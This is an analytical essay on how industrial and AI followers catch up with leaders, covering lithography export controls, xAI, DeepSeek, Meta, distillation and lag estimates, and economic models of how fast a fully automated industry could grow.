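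ASML has a financial interest in opposing US restrictions on its sales to China. Customers there provided 36% of its sales in 2024, and it expects them to provide about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, so it would have made some of this effort even without the restrictions.

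The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates chips from the machines that make them. With access to EUV, Chinese chipmakers would probably have produced better chips sooner, while Chinese machine makers would have had fewer customers and less money. The controls may therefore have delayed China's advanced chips but sped up the development of its lithography industry. If so, they help the incumbent most in the years before Chinese machines become good enough to use.

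China's steel plants also faced a Western embargo, and the ones that developed modern equipment were mainly those with trained staff. An embargo gives a latecomer a reason to build its own machines, but the latecomer still needs the skill to build them. China's success with etching equipment suggests that it has much of that skill, though less in precision optics.

In late November 2026 the US Congress was considering adding another measure, the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. The act would push the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more equipment, and would cover sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines. Limits on servicing would affect machines that Chinese firms already own. The firms could keep some running with stockpiled parts and their own technicians, but every machine they had to strip for spares would reduce their capital stock.

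## AI developers catching up with one another

Newcomers have caught up much faster in AI than in lithography, partly because most AI developers can buy or rent chips made with EUV machines, while China can't buy the machines themselves at any price.

An AI model stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the best models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

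### xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The next year, xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Musk said the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024), and the head of Super Micro, which supplied equipment, gave the same figure (Fortune, 2025). Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI's second Memphis centre reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable projects at other firms took around 15 months.

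xAI was so fast because much of what it needed already existed. The factory was standing empty, and Super Micro assembled the racks of processors in California and shipped them ready to plug in. According to Lockwood, much of the power came from portable gas generators, in an area that already exceeded federal air pollution limits. The 122 days therefore measure how quickly a rich buyer can put together capital that others have made.

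xAI first matched the leaders on 9 July 2025, two years after its launch, when it released Grok 4. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index, on which Grok 4 scored 147.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0.

xAI then slipped. In May 2026 its Grok 4.3 ranked only 17th on an index of model intelligence, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). That month SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, agreed to rent the whole of the first Memphis centre to Anthropic, a direct rival. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who took the deal as a sign that Grok might not stay among the best models.

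The recovery took three months. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on a different index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was 23 points more than Grok 4.3, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's. Some people in the industry credited the improvement to SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. 虎嗅网's *Grok 4.6上了牌桌，马斯克还差一部《奥德赛》* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 still lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic on long, multi-step tasks, but an Artificial Analysis test of such tasks put it level with one of Anthropic's leading models and behind another.

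Staying close to the leaders is expensive. SpaceX's AI division spent $23.6 billion on capital investments in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* lists about 770,000 processors at xAI's Memphis sites in 2026, including those rented to Anthropic. The count was 100,000 in September 2024, so it has doubled roughly every eight months, far faster than any country's capital has grown. Like Samsung, xAI could grow this fast because it drew money from other businesses and bought machines from an established supplier.

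### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023, had far less computing power than the leading American developers. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that does "reasoning", which means working through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier.

DeepSeek published the methods that made its models cheap to train and run. One method uses only some of a model's weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's V3 model, on which it built R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. A second method compresses what the model stores about earlier text. In a third, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a second large model to judge how well the first is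 doing.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

The $5.6 million covered only DeepSeek's final training run, though many people took it for the whole cost of catching up. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, which usually use more computing power than the final run. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips.

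The gain in efficiency was real, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, came within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a hundredth of the estimated computation. But V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4, and xAI had probably used its computing power inefficiently.

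DeepSeek still trailed the leading developers despite its efficiency. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and found it about eight months behind.

### Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had none of DeepSeek's shortages. Its capital spending was $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. More than three billion people used its apps, and it led in open-weight models until late 2024.

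Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking, and the public version did much worse. Meta also held back the largest Llama 4 model.

Meta then tried to buy the know-how it lacked. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. It also offered researchers at rival firms very large pay packages. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, scored 156.1, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

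Meta recovered within a year, much as Hynix had recovered in memory chips with the help of an engineer from Samsung. Meta's fall suggests that money and chips are not enough without people who know how to use them well. Its recovery is harder to interpret, because it changed its staff and spent more on computing at the same time. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models.

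### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier if Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

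Other studies use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains several of the newest estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government study of hacking ability.

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open with closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
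| The same (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open with closed models, hacking (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open with closed models, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open with closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese with American models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

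The general lags may be underestimates. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models.

A follower that is four months behind may take more or less than four months to match today's best model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, from the forward-looking lag, which depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. In June 2026, for example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. The best closed model by then scored 60, so the forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to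 reach 60.

In that case, the followers needed little time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July, scored 60 in August, compared with 63 for the best closed model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks before that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China 6 to 12 months behind in dangerous cyber abilities. But his estimate covered a narrower ability, and the hacking tests in the table fit it fairly well.

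### What followers borrow

Followers need far less computing power than the leaders did to reach the same level. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and that both grow fourfold a year. With the same methods, the follower would need 20 months to match the leader's present model, because its computing power would take that long to reach the leader's present level. If it matches the model after only six months, its computing power has only doubled, so it has used a fifth of what the leader used. Some of the saving comes from the follower's own ideas, but much comes from borrowing from others.

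Published research is the oldest way for AI developers to learn from one another. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. Companies now publish less, but knowing that something works helps competitors even without the details. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

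Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them. Samsung hired engineers from the leading firms, but Chinese AI developers have trouble outbidding the leaders for researchers. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Know-how also flows from followers to leaders, who hire followers' staff and can read their papers.

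Open weights let a newcomer skip the most expensive stage of training. It can download a model already trained on trillions of words and train it further for its own purpose. Leading developers can study these models too, but they gain less from weights worse than their own.

AI developers can also rent computing power. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the leaders, had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. It needed more computing power at once, and within a month it had access to more than 220,000 processors at xAI's first Memphis centre. The centre was available partly because of its design. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the mix of chip types made the centre poorly suited to training new models.

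Developers that rent chips depend on what the chips' owners and governments allow. Chinese developers have used American chips in data centres abroad, and on 19 November 2026 a new American rule began requiring licences for large-scale access of this kind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

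### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends thousands or millions of questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can pick up a skill that nobody has written down as a rule, as an apprentice might by watching a baker. The developer needs good examples, but no access to the stronger model's weights or design.

DeepSeek tested how well distillation works by training smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's outputs. On a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. OpenAI also distills its own large models into cheaper ones.

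What Chinese developers have taken from American models is harder to establish. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

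The accusations have since spread. In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). By September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies. In November, a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply training data.

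Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and the company has a commercial interest in tighter controls. Even an accurate count of exchanges does not show how much they improved the other model. Analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought distillation was not the only explanation for China's progress.

A delay at the Chinese developer Z.AI is better evidence, because it came when distillation had become harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that stronger safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one anonymous account, and a company that is running late may have an interest in blaming outside causes. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that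 month.

Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error on many practice problems, and a follower still has to build and run that training itself.

### What equal scores leave out

Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Anthropic had built better tools around its model. Scores can also mislead because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

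The difference in revenue is larger. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by over $65 billion after it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors earlier that year, but Cloutier and colleagues say hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work. Followers also earn less for the same ability because they compete on price. At release, Grok 4.6 cost at least 60% less per token than the OpenAI model it had matched.

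Open-weight models have nonetheless become widely used. In August 2026 Fireworks, which runs them for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI was handling for developers at the end of March. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models win customers for a task once they can do it cheaply, while closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Followers trail the leading AI developers most in computing capacity. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Followers have copied digital know-how within months, but they have not matched the leaders' capital.

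Developers who are catching up are also following a path that someone else has found. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of AI into three eras, each begun by a closed model, and measure how long open-weight models took to match it. They took about 17 months for early chatbots, 8.5 months for reasoning models and five to six months for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Three cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence that the lag is shrinking, but a closed developer went first in all of them. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so they could release about three more while an open developer was matching the first.

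Nobody knows how fast the followers would progress if the leaders stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese developers' abilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that depend on American models, chips or staff. If the leaders paused, a follower that relied mainly on distillation would soon run out of better answers to copy, while one with strong research of its own could overtake the leaders.

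### Rising budgets and the length of the lead

Larger budgets have not clearly lengthened the leaders' advantage so far. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Over roughly the same period, the average lag of open-weight models rose only from three months to four. The stricter version of the method gives six months for 2026, so the estimate depends more on the method than on the year.

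By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different measure, Artificial Analysis' index, and found that open developers' lag had fallen from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in June 2026. The decline looks steeper because the calculation starts when open developers had not yet matched o1. Epoch AI averages over a longer period, which smooths out such swings.

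One would expect a steady lag if the followers' computing power grew about as fast as the leaders'. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that this is roughly what happened, though data on total computing power are poor. Followers that stayed four months behind were keeping pace with the leaders but not catching up. By contrast, Samsung caught up in memory chips by advancing faster than its rivals.

The newsletter predicted that the gap between China and the United States would narrow little over the next two to three years, because American companies were building data centres worth tens of billions of dollars each while export controls limited China's supply of chips. It described the longer-run outcome as more uncertain, since China might make more of its own chips.

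## A fully automated industry: how fast AI could build capital of its own

xAI doubled its stock of processors roughly every eight months by buying them from Nvidia. An automated industry that supplied itself would have to make the processors, and also the chip plants, steel and power stations behind them. Its speed would depend on how quickly one complete set of machines could make another.

No economy has ever run without human workers, so every estimate comes from a model. Binder's calculation uses statistics on about 400 American industries and assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. It gives a doubling time of about a year, compared with more than seven years for Soviet capital when it was growing fastest.

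### From input-output tables to a growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. The steel entries, for example, show how much went to carmakers and how much to builders. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the tables show what production requires, though an economy that doubles every year would change far more than America did in those five years.

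Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), combines the tables with data on the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. These are enough to find the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. If everything grows at the same rate g, then for each good

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out capital + g × amount held as capital

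In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + g × Bx, where x lists each industry's output and the tables A, D and B give the inputs, replacements and capital that each unit of output requires.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how to find g. Each machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine factory makes one new machine a year, using 2 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

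To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its factories and 200 tonnes of steel, which takes another 50 machines in the steelworks. Of these 150 machines, 15 wear out each year. Replacing them takes 15 of the 100 new machines, and the other 85 add to the stock. The growth rate g is therefore 85/150, or 57% a year, and the stock doubles every 1.2 years.

This works only if a third of the machines are in steelworks. Suppose the economy starts with 100 machines in steelworks and 20 in machine factories, and that nobody can move a machine after installing it. It can make only 20 new machines a year. The best plan is to put them all into machine factories and let the surplus steelworks wear out. The economy reaches the right proportions after 2.3 years, when the total stock has roughly doubled. The next doubling takes only 1.2 years.

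Binder's calculation does the same for nearly 400 industries at once. A theorem about tables of positive numbers ensures that there is one best mix. In that mix, machinery rises from today's 1.1% of American output to 17.1%, and construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5%.

### Replacing workers with machines

In the model, robots and computers replace workers, and the economy has to build them like any other capital. Binder assumes a mass-produced humanoid robot body costs $30,000, since it needs parts similar to a car's. Working almost round the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

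Binder uses a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the computing needed to match a human brain. A server with eight processors can do about 30 times as much, and people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, so one server could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, or about $3,300 per worker replaced.

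These costs slow growth only slightly. The rates below are continuous, so 0.79 means that the economy multiplies by 2.2 in a year.

| How long plants run | Growth a year if labour is free | With central costs | With ten times the central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
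| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

In Binder's central case, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in ten and a half months. Even if costs are ten times as high and hours stay at current levels, it doubles in just over two years. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

A factor of ten may be too small a margin for computing, because estimates of the brain's computation span four orders of magnitude. Using a simpler model, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth of 30% a year looked unlikely at the hardware prices of the time if an AI worker needed ten times the central estimate of computation. Computing has become cheaper since, and today's AI already does some tasks for far less than people charge.

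New capital also takes time to build. If buildings tie up money for half a year before they are useful, and equipment for up to three months, growth falls to between 0.63 and 0.68 a year. If buildings tie up money for two years, growth falls to just under 0.5 a year. These delays are averages over the construction period, so a half-year delay corresponds to about a year of building work.

The delays don't include the time needed to learn to run the plant, which took Tesla and Panasonic years at their battery factory in Nevada. AI systems could copy what they learned at one plant to the next, but the first plant of each kind might still run poorly at first.

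People would also consume some of the output. If they consumed half and reinvested the rest, the economy would double about every 20 months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) questions whether owners would reinvest so much, because capital that only makes more capital eventually has no customers. Binder replies that countries and companies would reinvest to keep up with one another. There is also plenty of unmet demand, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

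### Starting from today's economy

Like the made-up economy with too many steelworks, today's economy has an unbalanced mix of capital. It has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals but few of the machines that make machines.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first considers a simple case in which investors put a share f of the economy's output into an automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If a unit of yearly output requires v units of capital, total output doubles after

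T = ln(1 + g × v / f) / g

Investing 13% of output, about what America now spends on physical capital, gives a doubling in roughly five years, while investing 0.1% gives one in about twelve. The share matters little because the time depends on its logarithm, so a small group of investors could start the process without the rest of the economy taking part.

Binder then models 71 industries separately, keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest to double because they need a lot of capital and are already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect.

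With plants running round the clock and no construction delays, utilities double in 2.4 years. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, they double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it saves 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

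Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of the $50 trillion of American fixed assets and houses are of little use as factories.

The model assumes that a planner directs all this investment and that robots can do every job on the first day. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated plants would have faults, both of which would add time. But firms will probably have automated a good deal of their work before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

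A fully automated industry could also run short of money while it is being built. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that machines may be able to copy themselves before their earnings can pay for the copies. Until then, part of the money has to come from workers' savings, which automation may be shrinking. "Breakaway" is the paper's term for the point at which income from capital and AI labour covers the investment that further automation needs.

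### Directing human workers first

AI could raise physical output before there are many robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones or headsets. In the second, robots replace them. In the third, tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise output about tenfold. They assume that AI guidance doubles the average worker's productivity, bringing it close to that of the best workers in the same firm, and that better management triples the average firm's productivity, bringing it close to that of the best firms. They attribute a further doubling to office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work. In a shorter post, also titled *The Industrial Explosion*, they suggest that this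 could happen within a few years.

The estimate looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of their advantage twice. Twice as many manual workers would also need twice as many tools. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling only the workers raises output by a third. The Italian firms that adopted American management methods in the 1950s gained only about 50% in 15 years, well short of threefold. AI could give far more detailed guidance than a factory tour, but a tenfold gain would be unprecedented.

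For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar suggest an initial doubling time of about a year, based on two methods. First, they compare American manufacturing's 2022 output, about $2.6 trillion, with its $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "billions", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, manufacturing could replace its own capital in about two years, and better management by AI might halve this. Second, they estimate that a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to about a year.

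These results agree with Binder's, but they are not independent support. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and both methods use today's prices in much the same way. Davidson and Hadshar add that, in practice, early doublings would probably take a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

They expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. Based on experience in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. In the third stage, the number of robots might double in days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, but robots, unlike these animals, would have to build chip factories to multiply.

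### How quickly factories could make robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, for Epoch AI, April 2026) starts from current factories and suppliers. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most of the robots went to research or marketing, so the trend may not continue once customers expect useful work.

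They asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared. For comparison, they looked at goods that countries had urgently needed in wartime:

| Product | Yearly output multiplied by, before the shock | During it |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
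| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would let established kinds of robots double every 10 to 16 months. Demand for robots that could replace workers might be much larger than these wartime needs. But governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, and even with that power America took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry.

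Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 staff to run them.

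The tightest part of the supply chain is precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year, and each robot in the study needs six of these, so current production would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if manufacturers rushed to expand it.

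Their estimates assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027, and give the yearly production rate three years later:

| | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible with rapid expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well. The plausible range roughly fits Binder's total of 20 million robots by the fourth year, though that model assumes they are in round-the-clock factories from the start.

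Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots building more robots. That feedback would matter little at first, since a few thousand robots can't do much of the work in a large factory. Once there were millions, leaving it out could make the later figures too low.

### Chips and jobs that machines can't do

In Binder's fastest-growing mix, data centres are 0.5% of output, and all electronics, including chips, are 6.4%. The economy could therefore spend heavily on chip plants without leaving other industries short of resources. But a shortage of one product can delay growth across the economy even if that product is a small part of the cost. ASML's planned 2027 output of EUV machines, which are used to make advanced chips, would add only about a quarter to the number already running. Doubling that number in a year would take almost four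 times the planned output, and the mirrors alone take months to make.

Robots could use less advanced chips, which don't require EUV, but they would need more hardware and electricity. The tables Binder uses don't separate the most advanced chips from simpler ones, so they can't show how much this would slow growth. Chips are more likely to delay the first few doublings than to stop growth, because an automated economy could devote a much larger share of its engineers to making EUV machines.

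Some jobs may resist automation. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (2021), a review of an earlier report by Davidson, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that whatever we remain bad at comes to dominate the economy. Farming, for example, has become so productive that in 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. As a result, farming is now only a couple of percent of the American economy, and further gains there hardly raise total output.

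Binder's answer is that people could move to the jobs that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of people to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general formula. If AI makes all tasks cheap except a share f, and people move into those tasks, output can grow by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

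| Share of tasks that still need people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 in 10 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 400-fold | 8,000-fold |

Binder's 20-fold figure is the worst case, in which tasks can't replace one another at all. The gains are smaller if people stay in their old jobs. Jones calculates that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would then raise income by only 50%. Davidson assumes easier substitution and gets a fourfold rise.

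So the number of jobs left matters a great deal, and so does whether people can learn to do them. An accountant may need years to become a mine electrician. People might also have to keep some jobs because AI can't be trusted to do them unsupervised, and these would affect growth in the same way as jobs AI can't do. Still, a 20-fold increase over ten years would be growth of about 35% a year.

### Energy, ores and slow construction

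An economy that doubles several times has to dig deeper for its raw materials. Binder tested this by making mines and wells need more capital for each unit they produce:

| Capital needed for all mining and drilling | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| As now | 0.79 |
| Twice as much | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.17 |

Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Metals would probably need only two or three times as much capital over the first several doublings, which by itself would lower growth by about 0.02.

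The industry could instead run on electricity. At the costs expected for 2030, growth would be about 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure includes only four hours of storage, too little to keep factories running through the night, so the real rate would be lower.

Power grids are also slow to build. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years, largely because of permits and lawsuits, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. By contrast, a company can finish a data centre in 18 to 24 months.

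These delays hurt a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. Capital that comes into use today is what the economy could afford when it was smaller. If all capital arrives L years after the economy pays for it, growth g satisfies

g = 0.79 × e^(−g × L)

If L is half a year, g is about 0.59, close to Binder's own result. If everything took seven years, as power lines can, g would be only about 0.20. Seven years is too pessimistic for most capital, and factories could build power stations next door instead of waiting for a line. Still, slow permits alone could lengthen the doubling time from less than a year to three and a half years.

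### Regulation and old infrastructure

Governments could forbid or restrict automated industry. Binder thinks this would only delay it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer, and others would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

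Controls on EUV machines have worked better, at least for eight years. A permissive country would also have to make or import steel, chips, machine tools and everything else in the input-output table, so the few countries that make the items that are hardest to make could slow it down considerably. Regulation would have less effect if the permissive country was China or the United States.

Jones doubts that economies could replace whole infrastructures at such speed. If productivity grew by 30% a year, it would double about every two and a half years, and people would need new transport systems, buildings and skills almost as soon as they had built or learned the last ones. Airlines and pilots would resist a better technology that would make their planes and training worthless. Jones also notes that most people live in countries that haven't fully adopted existing technology, often because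 those countries are badly governed.

Davidson replied that output could rise greatly without new infrastructure. Giving everyone the consumption of today's million-dollar spenders would raise average income a hundredfold. Jones answered that this is a different problem, because AI would somehow have to fix the corruption and conflict that keep countries poor.

Jones's argument is strongest against forecasts of rising living standards. It is weaker against Binder's calculation, which requires more factories of existing kinds but no new kind of transport. An automated industry on empty land would leave existing airports as they are. It would still have to connect to ports, mines and a grid, and owners who expected to lose money could block those connections.

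### When returns diminish

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that forecasts of explosive growth are highly sensitive to the value they assume for a, capital's weight in the standard growth model. If a is exactly 1, capital can grow at a constant rate forever. If a is slightly less, growth slows and eventually stops, and if it is slightly more, output reaches infinity in a finite time.

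*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) notes a related condition, that growth driven by capital usually requires machines that can easily replace labour. Binder assumes they can, which makes *a* equal to 1 except for land and natural resources.

Whether a is exactly 1 matters less for catching up than for growth without end. Suppose a is 0.9 and capital starts growing at a rate of 0.79 a year. By the time capital has grown a thousandfold, its growth rate has halved. Ignoring wear, the thousandfold increase takes 13 years, instead of the 9 it would take if a were 1. A small latecomer might not slow down even that much, because for most of that time it would use only a tiny part of the world's land and ores.

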